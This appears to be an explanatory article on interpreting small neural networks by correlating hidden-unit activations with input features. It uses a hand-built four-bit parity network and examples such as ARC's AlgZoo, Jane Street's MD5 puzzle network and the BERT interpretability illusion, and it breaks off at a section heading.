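# Explaining small neural networks by correlating hidden activations with input features

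## Small networks, hidden units and the limits of single examples

A neural network calculates in many small steps, each of which adds up some numbers, transforms the sum and passes on the result. Designers choose the layout, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections until the answers come out right, so nobody writes the method that the finished network uses. If the network is small enough to inspect completely, one way to work out that method is to run the network on many inputs, record every intermediate number, and find which properties of the input each number correlates with.

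This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks from the inside. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts a network's decision-making as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. Researchers have come near that standard only in very small cases. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, puts the present limit at toy models and small fragments of larger ones, and even that may overstate how well toy models are understood. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 adjustable numbers each. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest one that its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 of these numbers. They do not fully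 understand another with 432, despite substantial effort.

### Units, weights and features

A *hidden unit*, often called a neuron, is one of the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Its *activation* is the value it takes on a given input, so a hidden unit has one activation for each input.

The network computes an activation by multiplying each incoming number by a *weight*, adding the products, and applying a fixed function to the total. In a *threshold unit*, the function gives 1 if the total is above a set level and 0 otherwise. In a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), it keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with 0, which can be written ReLU(z) = max(0, z). ARC's recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and update the same hidden units after each, use ReLUs. Threshold units are easier to follow by hand, and for whole numbers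 the difference is slight because two ReLUs can replace one threshold unit: ReLU(k − j + 1) − ReLU(k − j) equals 1 when k is at least j and 0 otherwise.

An *input feature* is any quantity that can be computed from the input alone. Examples are the first bit of a binary string, the number of 1s in the string, and the largest number so far in a sequence. Investigators devise the features themselves, and the network may not use any of them.

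A *mechanistic explanation* identifies which steps the network performs and which weights perform them. In ARC's strict usage, a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is deduced from the network's structure, whereas sampling infers overall accuracy from individual examples. By this standard, statistics on recorded activations are a form of sampling. They can suggest what the steps are, but showing that the weights carry out those steps takes further work.

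### A network that computes the parity of four bits

The *parity* of a four-bit input is 1 if its *count of ones*, k, is odd and 0 if k is even. The following network computes the parity.

The network has four hidden threshold units, h1 to h4. Each receives all four input bits with weight +1, so its total input is k, the number of 1s among them. The thresholds are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so hj = 1 exactly when k is at least j. The output is h1 − h2 + h3 − h4.

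| k | Inputs with this k | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Hidden units that behave like this form a *thermometer code*, in which units switch on one after another as the count rises, and each stays on. Because the output weights alternate in sign, each unit that switches on cancels the effect of the one before, and the output flips between 0 and 1 with every added bit.

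The four-bit network contains 24 numbers (16 weights into the hidden units, 4 thresholds and 4 weights out). It was built by hand so that its explanation would be complete. Sharkey and colleagues list handcrafted networks among the ways to check an interpretation, since the interpretation can be compared with the true account of the network. The same comparison will reveal any statistic that is misleading about this network.

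### What two examples leave open

For the input 0100, each hidden unit receives a total of 1, which exceeds only the 0.5 threshold, so the hidden activations are 1, 0, 0, 0 and the output is 1. For 1011, the total is 3, so h1, h2 and h3 are on, h4 is off, and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1. Both outputs are correct because both inputs contain an odd number of 1s.

Now suppose an investigator has these two traces and not the weights, and wants to know what h2 does. It was 0 on 0100 and 1 on 1011. Plenty of descriptions fit:

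| Proposed account: h2 is on when... | Fits both traces? | Correct on how many of the 16 inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| at least two bits are 1 | yes | 16 |
| two neighbouring bits are both 1 | yes | 13 |
| the first bit is 1 | yes | 11 |
| at least three bits are 1 | yes | 10 |
| the last two bits are both 1 | yes | 9 |
| the second bit is 0 | yes | 5 |

There are 2^16 = 65,536 ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to the sixteen possible inputs, and two traces eliminate only three quarters of them. The remaining 16,384 candidates all agree with everything the investigator has seen. Most are too absurd as descriptions for anyone to propose, but the six in the table are not, and the traces give no reason to prefer one of these to another. The last of the six is wrong on 11 of the 16 inputs, whereas random guessing would be wrong on 8 on average.

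Looking at more examples helps less if the investigator selects them poorly. A common practice is to collect the inputs on which a unit is most active and look for what they share. Eleven inputs switch h2 on. If all sixteen inputs are sorted from 1111 down to 0000, the first seven that switch it on are 1111, 1110, 1101, 1100, 1011, 1010 and 1001. All seven begin with 1, so an investigator who stopped there could conclude with some confidence that h2 detects the first bit. The other inputs show that this is wrong, because h2 is off for 1000 and on for four inputs that begin with 0, such as 0110.

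The same thing happens in networks of practical size. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of the language model BERT by Bolukbasi and others, in which human annotators gave very different meanings to the same activation directions depending on which data set supplied the examples. They also note that strongly activating examples tend to suggest a plausible story even for arbitrarily chosen directions. A plausible story is therefore weak evidence of what a unit represents. It helps to include inputs on which the unit is inactive, and with four-bit inputs it is easy to include every one.

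### From agreement to correlation

Counting agreements over all 16 inputs identifies the right description of h2, but it has two flaws as a general measure. First, h2 is on for 11 of the 16 inputs, so a description that ignores the input and always answers 1 is correct 11 times, as often as the description based on the first bit. Second, many features, including k, are not binary, so we can't count how often they agree with the unit.

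The usual starting point is instead Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. Let aᵢ be the unit's activation on input i and fᵢ the value of the feature on that input, and let ā and f̄ be their averages over all the inputs. Then

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(fᵢ − f̄) / √[ Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (fᵢ − f̄)² ]

The coefficient measures how well a straight line relates the two quantities, from −1 for a perfect falling line, through 0 for no linear relation, to 1 for a perfect rising line. The always-on description now drops out because the coefficient is undefined for a constant. Over the 16 inputs, h2 has r = 0.40 with the first bit and r = 0.81 with k. The correlation with k is below 1 because h2 is a step function of k, not a linear one.

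The formula also shows exactly why the two traces are weak evidence. Two points always lie on a straight line, so on 0100 and 1011 alone, any feature that differs between the two inputs has a correlation with h2 of exactly 1 or −1. This is true of the first bit, the third bit, k, and the string's value as a binary number, so a perfect correlation on two inputs doesn't show which feature matters.

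Computing r for every hidden unit with every feature gives a table with a row for each unit and a column for each feature. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches to interpretability, one that starts from the parts of a network and looks for their roles, and one that starts from concepts and looks for the parts that correspond to them. The table can be used for the first approach by reading along a unit's row to find candidates for what it does, and for the second by reading down a feature's column to find the units that might carry it.

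### Earlier uses in networks and brains

The four-bit network is a tidied version of one that training produced. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described the training method now known as backpropagation in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986) and tried it on parity problems of two to eight bits. They pointed out that parity is difficult because the most similar patterns, which differ in a single bit, require different answers. Their networks had no direct connections from input to output, so the hidden units had to recode the input. After training, the hidden units were arranged, in the paper's words, "so that they count the number of inputs". The first came on when one or more bits were active, the next when two or more were, and so on, and their weights to the output alternated between positive and negative. Rumelhart and colleagues say they had not discovered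 this solution before testing the problem with their learning procedure.

That description is of the general pattern, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams drew as an idealised diagram. The one trained four-bit network whose hidden activations they printed counted zeros instead. It reached its solution after 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 inputs. In the technical-report version, the hidden units read 1111 when the input contains no 1s, then 1011, 1010, 0010 and finally 0000 as the number of ones rises to four. One unit switches off for each added 1, in an order (second, fourth, first, third) unrelated to position in the layer. With four bits, the number of zeros is odd exactly when the number of ones is odd, so counting zeros works as well as counting ones. An investigator who correlated these units with k would find only negative coefficients, though the principle is the same. Neither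 the sign of r nor which unit responds to which count can be predicted in advance.

Neuroscientists had by then been recording single cells over sets of stimuli for decades. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, trace the practice to the earliest studies of sensory systems. The standard result is a tuning curve, which plots a neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, studied 303 cells in the visual cortex of cats and show why the set of stimuli has to be broad. One of their cells did not respond to round spots of light, large or small. After trying many shapes, they found that a thin horizontal slit made it respond, and that the slit's exact place within the cell's field of view hardly mattered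 as long as it stayed horizontal.

Neuroscientists have correlated the firing of single neurons with a count in much the same way. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, showed monkeys arrays of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots while recording from 57 neurons in the parietal cortex. Firing rose with the number of dots in 14 neurons and fell in 17, with average correlations of 0.86 and −0.73. More dots usually means more lit area or a denser display, so a neuron that responded to either would also correlate with number. Roitman and colleagues therefore varied the arrays to balance total pixels, dot size and density. The four-bit network is easier to study in one respect, because it always gives the same activations for the same input and an investigator can try every input, but features that rise and fall together pose the same problem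 in both cases.

The researcher first chooses the inputs and lists candidate features, then records every hidden unit's activation on every input and measures how each unit depends on each feature. Where nothing on the list accounts for a unit, the researcher searches for other features and checks whether several units carry a feature together. After discarding relations that could be accidents or by-products of other relations, the researcher assembles the rest into a proposed algorithm. The final step is to test the algorithm by using it to predict activations and outputs, and by altering hidden units to see whether the output changes as it should if the algorithm is correct.

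## Choosing the inputs

Every figure in a table of units and features can depend on the set of inputs used to compute it. For example, the correlation of 0.81 between h2 and the count of ones holds for the sixteen four-bit strings, each counted once. An investigator can run every possible input, draw inputs uniformly at random, draw equal numbers of inputs for each value of a feature, or use the network's own training data.

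### Every possible input

If the network accepts few enough inputs, it is best to run them all, because the statistics then contain no sampling error and no unusual case is missed. Each extra input bit doubles the computation and storage required. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 inputs and twenty allow about a million, which an ordinary computer can run through a small network in seconds. Recording 16 hidden units at four bytes each takes 67 megabytes for 20-bit inputs and 275 gigabytes for 32-bit inputs, although an investigator who only wants the correlations can keep running totals and discard the activations.

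Checking every possible input is routine at 20 bits, realistic at 24 and a serious computing job at 32. Much beyond that, the investigator has to sample. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They chose four because it was the longest sequence for which they could feasibly check every input. There are 64^4 such sequences, about 16.8 million, which is also the number of 24-bit strings. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion, through language models of one, two and four layers.

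A network that reads real numbers, such as one of ARC's recurrent networks, has too many possible inputs to list. For a very small ReLU network, one can instead list the regions of input space within which the network is exactly linear. ARC did this for a 10-parameter network that compares two numbers. Six regions cover the whole plane, and checking each one gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. But the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and ARC no longer considers the approach viable for its 432-parameter network.

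Enumerating every input includes the rare ones, but they may still have almost no effect on an average. In the networks that Gross and colleagues trained, the part that copies a number to the output is unreliable for numbers below about 7. This matters only when all four numbers are that small, which is true of 7^4 = 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences, or about 0.01%. If the network got all 2,401 wrong, its accuracy over the full set would hardly change.

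### Random and balanced inputs

Uniformly random inputs suit questions about typical behaviour, such as how often the network is right. Their bits are also independent, so a unit that depends on one bit will not correlate with another bit merely because the two bits tend to agree. Their weakness is that they differ little in features that add up many small parts.

In a string of 16 random bits, each bit has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4, so the number of ones, k, has mean 8, variance 4 and standard deviation 2. Only 697 of the 65,536 possible strings (1 + 16 + 120 + 560), or 1.1%, have three ones or fewer. A random sample of 10,000 strings contains the all-ones string 0.15 times on average, and about six in seven such samples don't contain it at all.

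Suppose someone extends the parity network to 16 bits, with units h1 to h16 and the same alternating output weights. The unit h16 switches on only for the string of all ones, so it stays at 0 throughout most random samples of 10,000. In those samples, its correlation with anything is undefined, and removing it changes no output. An investigator would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the unit is dead. Similarly, h1 would look like a constant 1.

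*Balanced sampling* fixes this by drawing equally from each value of the feature. The investigator picks k from 0 to 16 with equal probability and then picks at random which k positions hold a 1. In 10,000 draws, each value of k appears about 588 times.

| k | Strings with this k | Expected in 10,000 random inputs | Expected in 10,000 balanced inputs | Weight that undoes the balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
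| 0 (or 16) | 1 | 0.15 | 588 | 0.00026 |
| 1 (or 15) | 16 | 2.4 | 588 | 0.0042 |
| 2 (or 14) | 120 | 18 | 588 | 0.031 |
| 3 (or 13) | 560 | 85 | 588 | 0.15 |
| 5 (or 11) | 4,368 | 667 | 588 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 1,964 | 588 | 3.34 |

At the lowest and highest counts, all 588 draws repeat a single string. The repeats add no new information, but they give that string as much influence on the average as any other count has. Balancing can change r by a large amount. Over all 65,536 strings, h16 has a correlation of 0.016 with k, although k completely determines h16. With balanced inputs, the correlation is 0.41. Balancing also shifts r in the four-bit network. Each correlation is correct for its own set of inputs, so a reported correlation means little unless the investigator states how they chose the inputs.

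A drawback of balancing is that it makes the bits correlated. In a balanced set, a string whose first bit is 1 probably has a high count, so its other bits are probably 1 as well. The correlation between any two bits is 1/3, compared with 0 in random strings. A unit that just copies the first bit has a correlation of 0.25 with k on random strings and 0.61 on balanced ones, so someone who saw only the second figure might mistake it for a counting unit. One precaution is to compare inputs with the same k. If the unit still changes with the first bit, it is responding to something besides the count.

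The investigator can also undo the balancing by weighting the inputs. If p(x) is the probability of input x under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the new one, then multiplying each observation by p(x)/q(x) before averaging recovers the original average. Wu and Hilton use this rule, known as *importance sampling*, to study rare outputs. Here the weight of a string is 17 times the share of all strings that have the same k, as shown in the table's last column. The same balanced set can therefore be used unweighted to study the extremes and weighted to study typical behaviour.

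Which feature to balance depends on the task. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, it would be the largest number. Drawing equally many sequences for each maximum from 0 to 63 would raise the share of sequences with the unreliable small numbers from 0.01% to 11% of the sample.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

Balancing helps only if the investigator can name the feature whose unusual values matter. The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle that doesn't identify such a feature. It released a network with all its weights and asked readers to work out what the network does. The network takes a short text and almost always outputs 0, including for the puzzle's sample input, "vegetable dog".

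Jane Street's designers had set the weights by hand to carry out MD5, a standard procedure that scrambles a text into a 128-bit number called a hash. Another solver's account, *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), counts 2,721 layers and room for 55 characters of input. The last two layers compare the 16 bytes of the hash with 16 stored bytes. For a computed byte v and a stored byte t, they calculate

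ReLU(v − t + 1) − 2 ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t − 1)

which is 1 if v = t and 0 for any other whole number. (It is the threshold unit made from two ReLUs, minus a second one whose threshold is one higher.) The final layer adds the sixteen results and subtracts 15, so the total is positive only if all sixteen bytes match.

A random text has about one chance in 2^128, or 3 × 10^38, of matching. In practice, random sampling will therefore produce only zeros, as would a network that ignores its input and always outputs zero. Wu and Hilton note that, in general, when an event has a probability well below 1/n, the average over n samples is almost always 0 and cannot distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20. Trying every text is also infeasible, since there are more than 10^78 ways to fill 55 places with only lower-case letters and spaces. Jane Street had also designed the network so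 that working backwards from a non-zero output by backpropagation would fail.

Solvers began with the hidden layers. Jane Street had advised them on the puzzle's page to start with the last two, and it later described how a university student called Alex did so. He saw that all the weights were whole numbers, which meant somebody had built the network by hand, and he recognised a comparison with 16 stored bytes. He then spent days turning the rest of the network into equations for a constraint solver. He reduced about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

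The layer widths repeated in 32 identical periods, which suggested a hash function. Alex typed in texts, used separate programs to calculate several common hashes of each as input features, and compared them with the activations in the second-to-last layer. Only MD5 matched. The comparison worked on ordinary texts, even though the output for them was always 0, because the hidden activations still varied from one text to the next.

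MD5 has no practical inverse, so Alex couldn't compute the text from the stored hash and had to guess texts and hash them. Hints in the puzzle pointed to two lower-case English words separated by a space. Alex found no match using a list of the 10,000 most common words, but found one with a longer list. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* gives the answer as "bitter lesson", the title of an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton.

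The network also had a fault that Jane Street had not intended. It computed the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters because it stored their length incorrectly. Someone who tested the MD5 explanation only on two-word phrases would have confirmed it every time. The useful feature here, text length, was easy to name and had only 55 values, so Alex could examine the network's behaviour at every length.

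Trained networks also have rare outputs, though less extreme ones. Wu and Hilton chose words and word fragments that their small language models output with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. Importance sampling, which drew more often from inputs likely to produce the chosen output, did best. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that for the rarest outputs, this method often finds no input that produces them, so it estimates their probability as zero. They instead search among possible hidden activations and break one very unlikely event into a series of more likely steps. However, their estimates depend on a fitted description of the activations, which may include combinations that no real input produces.

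### Training data and other data sets

A network's training data are the natural inputs for studying what it does in ordinary use. Training adjusted the weights to suit those inputs, and the network's behavior on very different ones may be accidental and unimportant. But features that could vary independently are often correlated in a particular data set, and the investigator then cannot tell which of them a unit responds to.

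In the four-bit network, the choice of inputs can determine which bit h2 appears to track. If a data set contains only strings that fill with 1s from the left (0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111), h2 equals the second bit exactly, with r = 1. If the strings fill from the right (0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111), h2 equals the third bit exactly. Two investigators using these data sets could each report a perfect correlation and disagree about what the unit does, even though its weights are the same. Over all sixteen strings, h2's correlation with either bit is only 0.40.

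The best-known example in a real network comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which showed that annotators' interpretations of a neuron change with the data. The study found the ten sentences in each of four text collections that most strongly activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from Quora suggested that it responded to questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia suggested historical events, or perhaps just sentences that begin with a date. In novels, the top sentences described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

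This neuron was typical. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of ten sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. Random weighted combinations of neurons produced patterns about as often as single neurons did (82%). Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes for these results. First, the collections occupy separate regions of the activation space. Second, sentences on similar subjects lie close together in that space, so the top ten tend to come from one cluster. Third, some annotators see patterns more readily than others.

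The problem remains when we look beyond the top sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues also sorted the sentences of each collection into fifths by a neuron's activation, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and word passed this test, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four collections. Some of the failures may be noise, since a word needed only 100 appearances in a collection to qualify. The 1.9% is unlikely to be chance, which would produce about one such pair in 13 million. A few relations therefore hold across very different texts, and testing on several data sets can identify them.

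Later researchers have adopted parts of this advice. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used top examples from at least two sections of a mixed text collection, but acknowledged that the illusion could still arise for a neuron that peaks in only one kind of text. Much recent work concerns sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a large model's activations as a much larger set of units, with only a few active at once. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports that these units are still usually labeled by showing a language model the top examples and asking for a description. It adds that even an accurate description may fit many other units equally well.

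Some studies now choose examples more broadly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of a unit's non-zero activations, then tested the description on separate articles, including inputs on which the unit was inactive. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) found that, for image models, adding the least activating images made predictions of a unit's activation substantially more accurate. But the top and bottom images for one unit did not show whether it responded to pale tail feathers, the tail's pose or the bird being in flight. If two features are linked throughout the data set, choosing examples from the whole range of activation can't separate them. In the strings that fill from the left, an investigator who looks at all five inputs, active and inactive, will still conclude that h2 copies the second bit.

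### Simplified inputs

Investigators can also make inputs that no data set contains. Often they set all but one or two elements to zero, so that any change in a hidden unit must come from the remaining elements. This works especially well in recurrent ReLU networks that have no bias terms and whose hidden state starts at zero, such as ARC's. Zeros before the first non-zero number leave every unit at 0, and if all the other inputs are zero, doubling that number doubles every later activation. Two runs, one with 1 followed by zeros and one with −1 followed by zeros, therefore show how the network responds to any single number at any position.

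Simplified inputs don't reveal behavior that depends on several elements at once. In the four-bit network, strings with at most two 1s never switch on h3 or h4, and all eleven of them fit the theory that the network detects exactly one 1, which fails only on the four strings with three 1s. An investigator also cannot add up the responses to separate elements to predict the response to them together, because a ReLU is not linear. For example, ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3, but ReLU(3 − 2) is 1. Hubel and Wiesel met the same difficulty in biology, with a cell that responded to a slit but not to spots of light.

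Replacing a number with zero can also change the answer in a task about the largest number in a sequence. If every number is negative, the zero becomes the new maximum. Simplifying the inputs can remove a network's mistakes as well. Martin Keane reports that ARC's 432-parameter network reaches 100% accuracy when he zeroes all but the two largest numbers, whereas ARC measured 95.3% on ordinary random sequences. His simplified inputs therefore include no examples of the errors that a full explanation would have to predict.

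## Measuring how one unit depends on one feature

After recording the activations, the investigator measures how closely each unit's activation follows each feature. Pearson's r measures only the linear part of a relation. More general statistics detect some of what r misses, but each has its own limitations. The figures below for the parity network use all sixteen four-bit strings, each counted once, unless the text names another set.

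### Correlation with the count of ones

Over the sixteen strings, k has mean 2 and variance 1. The unit h1 is on for every string except 0000, so its mean is 15/16 and its variance is 15/16 × 1/16 = 0.0586. The covariance of h1 and k is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The average product is 2, the same as the average of k, because the only string that switches h1 off has a k of 0 anyway. The covariance is therefore 2 − (15/16 × 2) = 0.125, and

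r = 0.125 / √(0.0586 × 1) = 0.52

The same calculation gives 0.81 for h2 and h3 and 0.52 for h4. The network's output, the parity, is 1 for the four strings with a single 1 and the four with three 1s. The average of its product with k is (4 × 1 + 4 × 3)/16 = 1, and the product of the averages is ½ × 2 = 1, so the covariance and r are both 0. Someone who relied on r would conclude that the output is unrelated to the number of ones, although k determines it completely.

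The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the layer contains a decoy unit g, which is on when either of the first two bits is 1. It ignores the third and fourth bits, so it does not count the ones. Its mean is 3/4 and its variance is 3/16. The k values of all sixteen strings add up to 32, and the four strings that leave g off (0000, 0001, 0010 and 0011) contribute 4 of that. The average of g × k is therefore 28/16 = 1.75, and the covariance is 1.75 − 1.5 = 0.25. This gives r = 0.25/√0.1875 = 0.58, a stronger correlation with the count than h1 has.

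The reason is that k is a sum. For any unit a and any set of inputs,

cov(a, k) = cov(a, x₁) + cov(a, x₂) + cov(a, x₃) + cov(a, x₄)

where x₁ to x₄ are the four bits. For h1 the four terms are 1/32 each, and for g they are 1/8, 1/8, 0 and 0. The correlation with k depends on the total and not on how the total divides among the bits, so r cannot distinguish a true counter from a unit that reads a few bits. A unit that simply added up the first three bits would have r = 0.87, higher than any of the four units that actually make up the thermometer code.

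Spearman's coefficient does not help here. It correlates the ranks of the values instead of the values themselves, and is commonly used for relations that rise steadily but not in a straight line. The many ties in k and h1 lower h1's coefficient to 0.44, and parity's stays at 0.

Pearson's r has done well in tests on yes/no features. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 ways to score how well a concept describes a unit. They damaged the labels marking where the right concept was present, either by deleting half of the positive labels at random or by adding false ones until there were twice as many. A useful score should fall in both cases. In image and language models, r fell for more than 99% of units in both tests, but Spearman's coefficient fell for only 64% and 49%. Most inputs neither contain a given concept nor activate the unit, and these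 inputs largely determine the Spearman score. When Oikarinen and colleagues scored right and wrong descriptions of units with a known role, r separated the two better than any other measure.

Those results don't carry over to features such as k, which have three or more values. The unit's average activations at those values may lie on a curve, and r can understate the dependence because it measures only the linear part. This can't happen with a yes/no feature, because a straight line can always pass through two averages.

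### Conditional mean curves

Grouping the inputs by the feature's value and averaging the unit's activation within each group shows the shape of the relation. These averages form the *conditional mean curve*, the equivalent of a tuning curve in neuroscience. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) lists single-neuron tuning among the most important analyses in neuroscience and notes that most such techniques apply directly to artificial networks.

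| Unit | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Decoy g | 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |

The curves show patterns that the correlation coefficient r does not capture. Each hidden unit's activation is a step function with its own threshold. Parity alternates between high and low, so a straight line fitted to it is flat.

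Similar curves have revealed such units in language models. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examined the OPT models, which have between 125 million and 66 billion parameters, and plotted how often each neuron was active at each of 2,048 positions in a text. Some neurons were active only before or only after a particular position, like the units of a thermometer code. Others switched on and off repeatedly as the position increased. In one layer of the smallest model, ten of these had nearly the same pattern, shifted relative to one another, and together they covered every position. Correlating them with position would have been a poor way to find them, for the same reason that r misses parity. Each strongly positional neuron had the same curve on encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code, which is good evidence that it responded to position and not to content.

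The curve for g is less helpful. It rises from 0 to 1 and levels off, as it might for a trained unit that counted ones and gradually saturated. But its value of 0.5 at k = 1 is the average of activations of 1 for 1000 and 0100 and 0 for 0010 and 0001. Averages can hide such differences, so the investigator also has to look at the spread of activations at each value of the feature.

### The correlation ratio

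The *correlation ratio*, written η² (eta squared), turns that spread into a single number. The variance of a unit's activation always splits exactly into two parts: the variance of the conditional means, and the average variance left within the groups. The correlation ratio is the first part as a share of the total. If a proportion p_v of the inputs have feature value v, and the unit's average on them is m_v, then

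η² = Σ p_v (m_v − ā)² / Var(a)

The squared correlation ratio, η², runs from 0, when all the conditional means are equal, to 1, when inputs with the same feature value always produce the same activation. It is never smaller than r², and the two are equal when the conditional means lie on a straight line. A large gap therefore indicates that the conditional means follow a curve or a zigzag.

For h1, the conditional means are 0 for the one string with k = 0 and 1 for the other fifteen. Their variance is

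(1/16)(0 − 15/16)² + (15/16)(1 − 15/16)² = 0.0586

which is the whole variance of h1, so η² = 1. For parity, half of the strings have a conditional mean of 0 and half have a conditional mean of 1. The variance of the means is ¼, as is the variance of the output, and η² is again 1. It is also 1 for h2, h3 and h4.

The decoy's overall mean is 0.75, and the variance of its conditional means is

(1/16)(0.75)² + (4/16)(0.25)² + (6/16)(0.083)² + (5/16)(0.25)² = 0.0729

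Dividing this by the total variance of 0.1875 gives η² = 0.39. The remaining 61% of g's variance is among strings with the same count k, so g must also depend on something else. The strings with k = 1 that switch g on are those whose 1 is in one of the first two places, which suggests that the position of the 1s matters too.

Researchers also use η² on large models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) scored neurons with several hundred automated yes/no tests, such as whether the current word fragment contains a digit or is all in capitals. The score was the fraction by which a neuron's variance falls once the answer to the test is known. This fraction is η², which equals r² when the feature has only two values.

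Unlike r, η² can change when the two variables are swapped. The count k determines h1, but h1 explains only 0.27 of the variance in k. For parity, this share is 0, because strings with odd counts and strings with even counts both contain two ones on average. To find what a unit responds to, the relevant η² is the share of the unit's variance that the feature explains.

If the feature is a real number, such as the largest number so far in a sequence, the investigator must sort its values into ranges before averaging, and narrow ranges raise η² artificially. If each range contains only one input, there is no spread within ranges, so η² is 1 for any feature. Even with 100 random inputs and ten equal ranges, an irrelevant feature has an average η² of about 0.09 by chance.

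The correlation ratio also misses any effect that leaves the average unchanged. For example, depending on the first bit, a unit's activation might be 2 or 4 when the second bit is 0, and 1 or 5 when the second bit is 1. The average is 3 in both cases, so η² for the second bit is 0, even though the activation determines the second bit exactly. *When is Menzerath-Altmann law mathematically trivial?* (2012), a paper on a statistical law of language, explains that independence implies a correlation ratio of 0, which implies r = 0, but that neither implication works in reverse.

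One way around this is to rescale the activation first. *On the Importance of Asymmetry and Monotonicity Constraints in Maximal Correlation Analysis* (2019) does so for a well-known pair of dependent variables whose correlation ratio is 0, and obtains a much larger correlation. In the example above, replacing the activation with an indicator of whether it exceeds 4 raises η² for the second bit from 0 to 1/3. *A survey of some recent developments in measures of association* (Chatterjee, 2022) describes another option, a coefficient that estimates a quantity that is 0 only when two variables are independent and 1 only when one is a function of the other. For a unit that is either on or off, η² already has both properties, because the unit's average activation determines how often it is on.

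### The same unit with different inputs

Balancing the inputs by k changes most of these numbers. The variance of k rises from 1 to 2. For h1, which is now on for 80% of inputs, the covariance with k becomes 2 − (0.8 × 2) = 0.4, and r becomes 0.4/√(0.16 × 2) = 0.71.

| Unit | r, each string equally likely | r, each count equally likely | η², each string equally likely | η², each count equally likely |
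|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h4 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 and h3 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Decoy g | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

Because r depends on the inputs as well as the unit, a higher r on a different set of inputs doesn't mean that the unit follows the feature more closely. The decoy still scores higher than h1 after the change. Its η² also rises, because its activation differs between two halves of the strings with k = 1, and balancing gives those strings less weight. If k fully determines a unit's activation, however, η² is exactly 1 no matter how often each count occurs.

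Balancing does not change the conditional mean curves for the decoy or the other units, because it alters how often each count occurs but not which strings make up a count. Changing the strings would change the curves. For example, g equals h1 on all five strings that fill with 1s from the left, so no statistic computed on only those strings could distinguish the two.

Balancing causes less trouble when researchers can vary the features separately. *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning* (2024) correlated units with the colour, number and size of objects in images. For each feature, the test set had 20 images for each of six values, with random values for the other features. A picture of five objects can be any colour, so balancing the number of objects does not link it to colour, whereas balancing the count of ones always links the bits.

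Choosing inputs by the unit's own activation makes r even less reliable. To imitate a common shortcut, Oikarinen and colleagues also computed r on 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of a unit's activations and 25 random ones. This r often did not fall when they added false labels. Suppose a concept is present in 0.2% of inputs, and false labels mark another 0.2%. A random sample of 25 will contain a falsely labelled input only about one time in twenty, so the false labels usually cannot affect the score.

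### Regression on several features

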